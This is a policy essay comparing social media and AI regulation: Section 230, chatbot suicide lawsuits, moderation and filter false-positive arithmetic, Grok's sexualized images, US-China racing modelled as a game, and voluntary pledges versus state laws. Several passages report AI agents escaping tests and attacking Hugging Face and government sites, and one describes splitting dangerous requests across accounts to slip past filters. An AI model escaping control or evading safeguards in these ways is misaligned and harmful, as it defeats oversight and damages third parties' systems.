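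Meta argues that Kaley was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, because nobody would scroll endlessly through dull posts. But autoplay works with almost any popular video, so a jury can judge the feature without judging a particular post. The verdict concerns one person and does not settle the scientific dispute about teenagers in general.

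About 2,400 federal lawsuits make similar claims. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to stop them early because Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid trial. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) objects that Meta can afford years of litigation but small services cannot, so they may delete users' posts to avoid being sued. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims that companies failed to warn about addictive design. The first school-district trials begin in February 2027.

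Meta's settlement with the states also arose from claims about design. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no liability. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying a matching sum. Lawsuits can therefore produce something close to industry-wide rules, though lawyers negotiate those rules in private. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, complained that the agreement lets Meta define harm.

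### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The design argument is simpler against a chatbot because the harm doesn't involve another user's post. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with Google, which had close ties to the developer. Fortune quotes an expert who thought it telling that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 as a defense.

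Character Technologies instead argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including those about defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

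The free-speech question affects more than whether companies pay damages. If a chatbot's output had no constitutional protection, a government could order chatbots not to criticize the president. Courts could prevent this by protecting users' access to information while still allowing claims over, for example, a companion chatbot that poses as a real person to a child.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Unlike Character Technologies, OpenAI also invoked Section 230 as a defense.

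A jury in such a case would have to decide whether repeated advice to seek help was an adequate precaution if the conversation then continued. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so the jury's decision would depend partly on how well the company's moderation worked.

### How developers moderate a model

A social media moderator judges a post that already exists. A developer tries to prevent harmful output before anyone sees it:

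1. It writes a policy on which requests the model should answer, refuse or handle with care.
2. It trains the model on examples and reward signals that reflect the policy.
3. Testers try to make the model break the policy, and the developer trains it again on what they find.
4. Once the model is in use, separate software checks requests and draft answers and blocks some of them.
5. The developer suspends accounts that persistently seek prohibited help.

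A mistake in training a model can affect every conversation on a subject, whereas a moderator who wrongly deletes a post affects only that post. The training mistake can also be harder to notice. Someone whose post is deleted can usually see that it has gone, but a user who gets a vague answer about abortion law cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its developer trained it to be cautious. Researchers also have no deleted text to examine.

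Even accurate filters block many harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million messages seek help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest:

dangerous messages blocked = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless messages blocked = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one in 100 blocked messages would be dangerous. That many false alarms may be acceptable for stopping a biological attack but not for preventing rude jokes, so strictness should vary by subject.

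The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post and a way to complain. AI developers could do something similar by publishing their policies and telling users when a filter has blocked an answer. Complaining is less useful against a trained refusal, because correcting it may mean retraining the model. Outside testers can help by sending many versions of the same question and looking for patterns that a single user would miss.

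### Chatbots and Grok under European and British law

The DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act were built around services that carry other people's material, so they cover chatbots unevenly. The DSA covers platforms and search engines, and the threshold for its strictest duties is 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, and the European Commission began to consider whether those duties should apply. A private conversation that involves no search fits the DSA less well.

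In Britain, the regulator Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share chatbots or AI-made material with each other, AI tools that search several websites, and tools that can generate pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user could fall outside all three categories.

Regulators soon used both laws to investigate X over images made by Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. X then restricted the feature. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. The Commission opened its own two weeks later to examine, among other things, whether X had assessed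 the risks before adding Grok's functions.

Regulators could act because Grok published its pictures on a social media platform. If Grok had sent them only to the people who asked for them, the duties to deal with shared material would not have applied in the same way, although the pictures could have done as much harm once those people passed them on. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

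In the United States, a chatbot's developer is easier to sue if Section 230 immunity doesn't cover the chatbot. Falling outside the EU's Digital Services Act also frees the developer from its duties to assess risks and submit to audits. Europe therefore has more reason to write separate rules for chatbots, whereas American courts can apply ordinary liability law.

### Agents, harmless pieces and unreleased models

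Rules about speech are of little use when an AI agent acts. If an agent breaks into a company's computers or empties a bank account, deleting a message does not undo the damage. Techdirt describes an August 2026 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit held that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing." Identifying that person is difficult. It might be the user who set the task, the business that deployed the agent or the developer that trained it, and perhaps none of them intended a break-in.

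Moderation also works poorly when answers are dangerous only in combination. An attacker can divide a project into questions that a student might ask about chemistry, shipping and laboratory equipment, and spread them over several accounts or models, so that each answer would pass a filter. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across conversations, but this means monitoring far more of what innocent users write, and no developer can see what a rival's model has answered.

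Content moderation doesn't help when an unreleased model causes harm during a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because there is no post to remove or user to warn.

### Product safety and professional duty

Product liability law fits some of these cases better because it covers how a company designs and tests what it sells. In many American states, a plaintiff can show a defect by proving that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Garcia could argue that a companion app should have checked ages and ended romantic role-play with children. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

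American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot is like the book when it explains history, but a user who relies on it to tell which mushrooms are safe is using it more like a chart.

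It is also hard to identify a better design for a model with so many uses. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Ending all those conversations might protect some users but leave others with nobody to talk to. Product liability law also generally requires physical injury or property damage, so it would not help someone like Walters, whose complaint was about harm to his reputation.

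Professional duties would set a stricter standard for personal advice from chatbots. Doctors and lawyers must be competent, keep confidences and put the client's interests ahead of their own. A chatbot company under similar duties could not use what a user said about their debts to sell them an expensive loan. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed duties of this kind for online companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company which profits from its users' data cannot easily be loyal to them.

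Professions also have licenses and agreed methods, while one model may give legal, medical and gardening advice in the same hour. Professionals owe their duty mainly to their clients, so it would have done little for Hugging Face, an outsider to OpenAI's test. Their duties to strangers are hard to apply at a chatbot's scale. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist who misjudges one patient in a thousand may raise one false alarm in a career, but a chatbot with 800 million users and the same error rate would wrongly report 800,000 people.

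## National security and the race with China

Liability law deals mainly with harm that companies do to people at home. Opponents of strict AI rules also worry about competition from other countries, because a law that slows American developers does not slow Chinese ones. Social media companies made a similar argument with little success.

### Foreign rivals in social media policy

Most social media laws had nothing to do with rivalry between countries. Australia set its age limit to protect children, and American states sued Meta over addicted teenagers. Making feeds less absorbing might cost a country's companies some revenue, but it did not make the country easier to attack. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an April 2018 Senate hearing, photographed by a journalist, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, but the FTC still sued to break up the company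 in 2020.

Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election was an exception. The Kremlin-backed Internet Research Agency used social media to sow discord and influence the result, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media*, 2019). Its posts may have reached 126 million people on Facebook.

A foreign influence campaign may reach people without persuading them. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared American users' exposure to the campaign with changes in their views. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and attitudes or votes. It covered only Twitter, so posts on Facebook could have had different effects.

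Congress held many hearings but passed little. The Honest Ads Act, which senators introduced in October 2017, would hold online political ads to the same disclosure rules as those on television and radio. Members have introduced it in several sessions of Congress, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns for it. The bill would not have covered most of the Russian campaign, which relied mainly on ordinary posts. In 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that had warned the platforms about foreign influence, as Lawfare reported.

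### TikTok from the ban to the new owners

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, and Chinese law requires it to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. American officials feared that Beijing could demand data on TikTok's users or have ByteDance secretly change what those users saw. The dispute was about who controlled an app that Americans already used, not about whether the United States could build a better one before China did.

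- **August 2020:** President Trump orders a ban and a sale. Courts block the ban.
- **2021–2022:** ByteDance negotiates with the Biden administration, which decides that the security measures on offer are inadequate.
- **April 2024:** Congress gives ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's US operations. After that, American companies may no longer distribute or host the app.
- **January 2025:** The Supreme Court upholds the law. TikTok briefly goes offline, then returns when Trump promises more time.
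- **January 2026:** A new joint venture takes over TikTok's American data and moderation.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court found that the danger to users' data was enough to justify the law. The government did not have to show that China had already taken any data, because courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. The majority left open whether the fear of a manipulated feed would also have been enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that, writing that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion."

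The ruling somewhat supports anticipatory rules for AI, since the Court let Congress act on a reasonable forecast of harm. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app. An American AI developer challenging a safety law could point out that no foreign adversary controls the company.

Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent of TikTok's American joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture stores American data with Oracle and retrains the ranking software on that data. Gordon's *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (2026) points out that ByteDance still owns the software and that the deal closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years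 earlier.

The 2024 law forbids continued cooperation on the ranking software, so it is doubtful that the deal complies. But the law leaves that judgment to the president, and Trump approved the deal. Within days of the takeover, users accused the new company of suppressing criticism of Trump, and the company blamed a power failure. Whatever the cause, the change of owner only moved control of the feed to different people.

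### The argument for racing

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. People who accept this view expect better AI to help armed forces break into enemy computers, analyze intelligence and plan operations. They also expect that the country whose AI the world adopts will set technical standards and earn the money to build the next generation. Falling behind could be permanent if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months might keep growing. They conclude that the United States should not accept limits that China can ignore.

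Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls America's lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve that lead.

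The argument is strongest against rules that would delay training for a long time. It barely applies to age checks for companion chatbots, which would not slow work on military models. It even supports some safety rules, such as requiring developers to protect their weights from theft, because this also protects the American lead.

### How Chinese rules compare

China regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-made material. The July 2026 rules on humanlike services added duties toward users who become attached to a chatbot.

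In these areas, Chinese companies must meet more requirements before releasing a model than most American ones. But the rules serve mainly to control information and protect consumers. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like the one from which OpenAI's models escaped. China's 2025 guidance on dangers such as loss of control was voluntary. American officials are therefore right that China does not strictly limit frontier research, but wrong if they imply that its companies can release whatever they like.

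### Racing as a game

A simple game shows what the two sides of this debate disagree about. The United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back.

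Now suppose that racing is dangerous to everyone, for example because a model might escape and attack computers around the world. Each country that races imposes an expected loss of c on both:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | −c, 3 − c |
| **US races** | 3 − c, −c | 1 − 2c, 1 − 2c |

The United States does better by holding back if:

2 > 3 − c, when China holds back

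−c > 1 − 2c, when China races

Both conditions are true once c is greater than 1, so each country should hold back no matter what the other does, and neither needs a treaty. If c is 0.5, each is still tempted to race, even though they end up with 0 each instead of 2.

A supporter of racing might object that the game understates how bad it is to fall behind. Suppose a country that holds back alone gets −5 instead of 0, before subtracting c. Then, if China races, the United States should hold back only if c is greater than 6. For any c between 1 and 6, each country does best by copying the other, so each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

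That makes verification important. In the original game, suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and each has a chance v of catching the other if it cheats. A country that catches a cheater starts racing too, soon enough to cancel the cheater's head start. Cheating doesn't pay if:

(1 − v)(3 − c) + v(1 − 2c) < 2

v > (1 − c)/(2 + c)

With no shared danger, inspectors would need a better than 50 percent chance of catching a cheater. If the shared danger, c, is 0.5, a 20 percent chance is enough. An agreement between countries that take the danger seriously can therefore survive with weaker inspections. Inspectors could look for large clusters of chips, but secret improvements in algorithms would be much harder to detect.

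The payoffs are invented, and the game treats each country as one player even though American companies also race one another. The game still explains why people who agree about China can disagree about racing. Someone who thinks catastrophic misalignment is speculative will put c near 0, while someone who fears human extinction within a decade will put it far above 1. Countries can also disagree about c. If the United States believes c is 2 and China believes it is 0.2, the United States will hold back and China will race.

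Social media regulators seldom faced this problem. A harmful feed mostly hurts the people who use it, so a country could protect its own users without waiting for other countries to act.

### What rivalry adds to government power

Rivalry with China makes limits on AI harder to pass. The Action Plan told federal agencies to find and remove rules that needlessly hinder AI, and ITIF had already described the contest as an "industrial war".

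Yet the same rivalry gives governments powers they never had over social media feeds. Washington controls exports of advanced chips because it fears China's military. The Action Plan also called on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test frontier models for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the center's predecessor examine major new models before their release. No American agency had comparable access to new versions of Facebook's ranking software.

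National security powers cover only part of the problem. A security agency will test whether a model can help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but it has little reason to study how the model affects lonely teenagers. It may also keep its findings secret. A government that wants to use a powerful model itself may be slow to restrict it.

### Chinese models inside American companies

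On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They make their own version of the "too late" argument, with Huawei as the precedent. Huawei's cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers after Congress had warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

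The committees found that Chinese models are already widespread because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

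The chairs also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities, and that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent on its technology. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies.

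The comparison with Huawei and TikTok holds only partly. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops supporting it, so it should be easier to stop depending on a model than on a supplier's equipment. But nobody can inspect a model's weights as easily as a program's source code, and a company may not know which model is inside a product it buys.

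The danger from attackers is more serious. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, though their own example suggests a gap of about five months, which is only slightly smaller. Zhipu's model is alarming because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

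*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes some of the report's 12 recommendations. Under these, Congress would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and companies would list the models inside their products. A list would cost little and would help a company respond when someone finds a flaw in one of them. A ban might reduce the risk of hidden faults in important systems, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

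The chairs also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. This would give companies an alternative to China's Qwen, but rivalry with China also pushes the government to encourage the kind of release that is hardest to undo.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Chow reports that former officials think the talks can give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first exchange took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

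Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing quickly if an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank. Without that warning, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim did not know who was responsible.

Bessent also expects the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release, which could bring their estimates of the danger closer. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither has promised to slow down. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

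According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program approved its launch. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement letting each country inspect the other's largest data centers would do more to make restraint credible than another pledge about how their armed forces make decisions.

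## Voluntary promises, early immunity and the first AI laws

Much of the restraint on American AI developers also comes from voluntary pledges, although the first binding laws now apply to these companies. If the first legal arrangements for a young industry tend to last, the balance between pledges and laws may be hard to change later.

### Carson's argument from Section 230

Brad Carson, a former congressman, heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March that Congress risked repeating with AI the mistake it had made with Section 230. The argument has five steps:

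1. In 1996, Congress wanted to let online services moderate posts without becoming liable as publishers. Only 7 percent of Americans had internet access, and nobody could foresee what those services would become.
2. The protection became far broader than that problem required. Some critics blame the law's wording. Others blame the *Zeran* ruling, which ended the older rule that a distributor could be liable for harmful material it knew about.
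3. Case law stopped developing, because the immunity kept courts from working out when a platform should pay for harm.
4. Legislation stalled as well. Federal law overrode the states' attempts, and Congress could not agree on a replacement.
5. Preemption, in which a federal law or policy stops states from applying their own rules, would do the same to AI unless Congress put a federal framework in their place.

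Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law" because it settled who could govern the industry but not how, and warns that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law."

Early immunity delayed the law by about a generation. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to deal with sex trafficking. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim over Snapchat's speed filter in 2021, 24 years after *Zeran*. The Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the same month as Carson's testimony.

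Early immunity did less to delay new duties in Europe. In 2000, the EU gave hosting services a weaker immunity, which they lose if they know about illegal material and leave it up. The Digital Services Act kept that immunity in 2022 and added new duties. An early immunity can therefore last without blocking regulation, as long as legislatures stay free to impose other duties.

Carson also treats preemption as a form of immunity, but it does not have to be one. Congress could block state statutes on how companies develop AI and still let injured people sue for negligence.

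Carson would accept preemption in exchange for a real federal framework. That framework might include agencies that set liability standards for each category of risk, a market for independent audits, and compulsory insurance that costs more for more capable systems.

### The case for immunity and for one set of rules

Section 230's defenders argue that small services needed it most. Suppose a restaurant threatens to sue a review site with five employees over a harsh review. Without immunity, the site would probably delete the review, even if it was true, because a lawsuit could cost more than the site earns in a year. Facebook could have afforded to fight the lawsuit. Carson thinks courts could have worked out fair rules case by case, but a small service might have gone bankrupt in the meantime.

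A similar argument favors one national law for AI. If complying with each state's rules cost $200,000, complying in all fifty states would cost $10 million. That is half the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some evidence suggests that such costs matter. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, though some of those may have misused people's data.

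The technology industry association CCIA (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI rules across the states. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes new state laws on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. Levy adds that after governors objected, legislators retreated from broader bills, such as those that would have held developers responsible for biased systems.

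The argument that regulation burdens newcomers is weak against the state laws on frontier AI, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also amended its law to resemble California's, so a developer that already complies with one spends much less to comply with the other. The argument is stronger against rules for chatbots or hiring software, which many small companies sell.

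### Federal preemption since 2025

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not cancel those laws by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. An agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power, so EPIC's claim about agencies depends on whether any existing statute does so for AI.

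The White House then asked Congress to preempt state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal by July.

A June draft bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that it would also have written existing federal programs into law. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption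 of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft met part of Carson's demand by replacing state rules with audits. Its three-year limit could be extended, as happened with an earlier measure. In 1998, Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

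Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

### Promises that platforms withdrew

Voluntary restraints often do not last as long as legal protections, which may remain in force for decades. In 2020, Meta opened its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that can overrule the company on individual posts but can only advise it on general policy. The board showed some independence in 2021 when it criticized Facebook for suspending Trump without setting an end date.

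In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking program, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and limited its automated searches to serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg said that moderators had removed too many harmless posts and that fact-checkers had been politically biased. In April, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had acted hastily and had not shown whether it had studied the effects on human rights. The board could still order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, but it could not make the company reinstate the fact-checking program.

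Meta may have been right about some of the posts, but the lesson for AI is that the company could reverse years of policy without anyone else's consent. Twitter did the same when it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in 2022 and left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation the next year. It could not opt out of the DSA, a binding law under which the Commission later fined it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* concludes from such cases that voluntary AI pledges are no more than a "handshake agreement".

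### How AI companies changed their safety frameworks

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced AI companies' first joint pledges, a set of voluntary commitments on safety. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) already noted a growing view that binding law would be crucial. The companies also began to publish safety frameworks describing the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the developer would then take.

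| Developer | First framework | A later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | In February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It added regular risk reports. |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | In April 2025, it allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. |
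| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | In September 2025, it added models that manipulate people or resist human control. |

Revisions do not always weaken a framework, since Google's widened its own. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, both gave themselves more freedom because of what rivals might do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That is a serious argument, but it means the promise was weakest when people most needed it, in a close race between developers of capable models.

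### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure the model does not break into other systems.
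2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord had no dates until December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies then agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* contains a weaker commitment for board committees, which "will aim" to meet by the same day. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

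The Accord sets no legal penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a deception case against a company that lied to customers about having an auditor, but probably not against one that openly missed the deadline.

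The government can punish a developer in other ways. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after private negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

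Secrecy can also hurt smaller companies. In August, the government and leading developers agreed on another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with its secrecy. People who worry that state laws favor incumbents should worry about this too, because state laws are public and newcomers can read them.

### What the first laws require

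California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, finds that these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
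| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
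| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California will also begin to approve and oversee organizations that verify AI risks.

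SB 53 partly solves the problem of withdrawn promises. A large developer such as Anthropic can still drop a promise, but it must follow the framework it has published, and if it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods.

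The EU could fine a company with worldwide revenue of $40 billion a year up to $1.2 billion. A $1 million fine in California equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. California's law therefore depends more on publicity than on fear of a fine.

Enforcement is still at an early stage. California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, is due to begin publishing anonymous summaries in 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the choices California makes in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. In Europe, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

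### Years from mass adoption to binding duties

Checking whether AI regulation is repeating the delay in regulating social media requires a common starting point. One reasonable choice is when the leading product reached 100 million users. Facebook did so in August 2008 and ChatGPT, by a widely cited estimate, in January 2023.

| Rules | Start | Years after 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's law on illegal posts | October 2017 | 9.2 |
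| The DSA's duties for the largest platforms | August 2023 | 15.0 |
| China's rules for generative AI | August 2023 | 0.6 |
| The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2.6 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3.0 |

By this measure, the claim is wrong, because the EU took 15 years to impose its main duties on the largest platforms and less than three to impose duties on general-purpose AI. The table leaves out general laws that already applied. For example, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to restrict ChatGPT in March 2023, two months after the chatbot reached 100 million users.

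Lawmakers acted much sooner on AI than they had on social media, but AI models changed much more in that time than social media had. At METR's estimated doubling time of about 131 days, the length of tasks AI models could finish grew about 130-fold before the EU's duties began.

### Whether the duties reach the main risks

Early laws are of limited use if they don't cover the most dangerous activities. In the escapes of 2026, the danger arose during tests. MacCarthy and Beier note that the attacks also reached government websites in Australia and the United States. They quote Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who wants safeguards for "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors."

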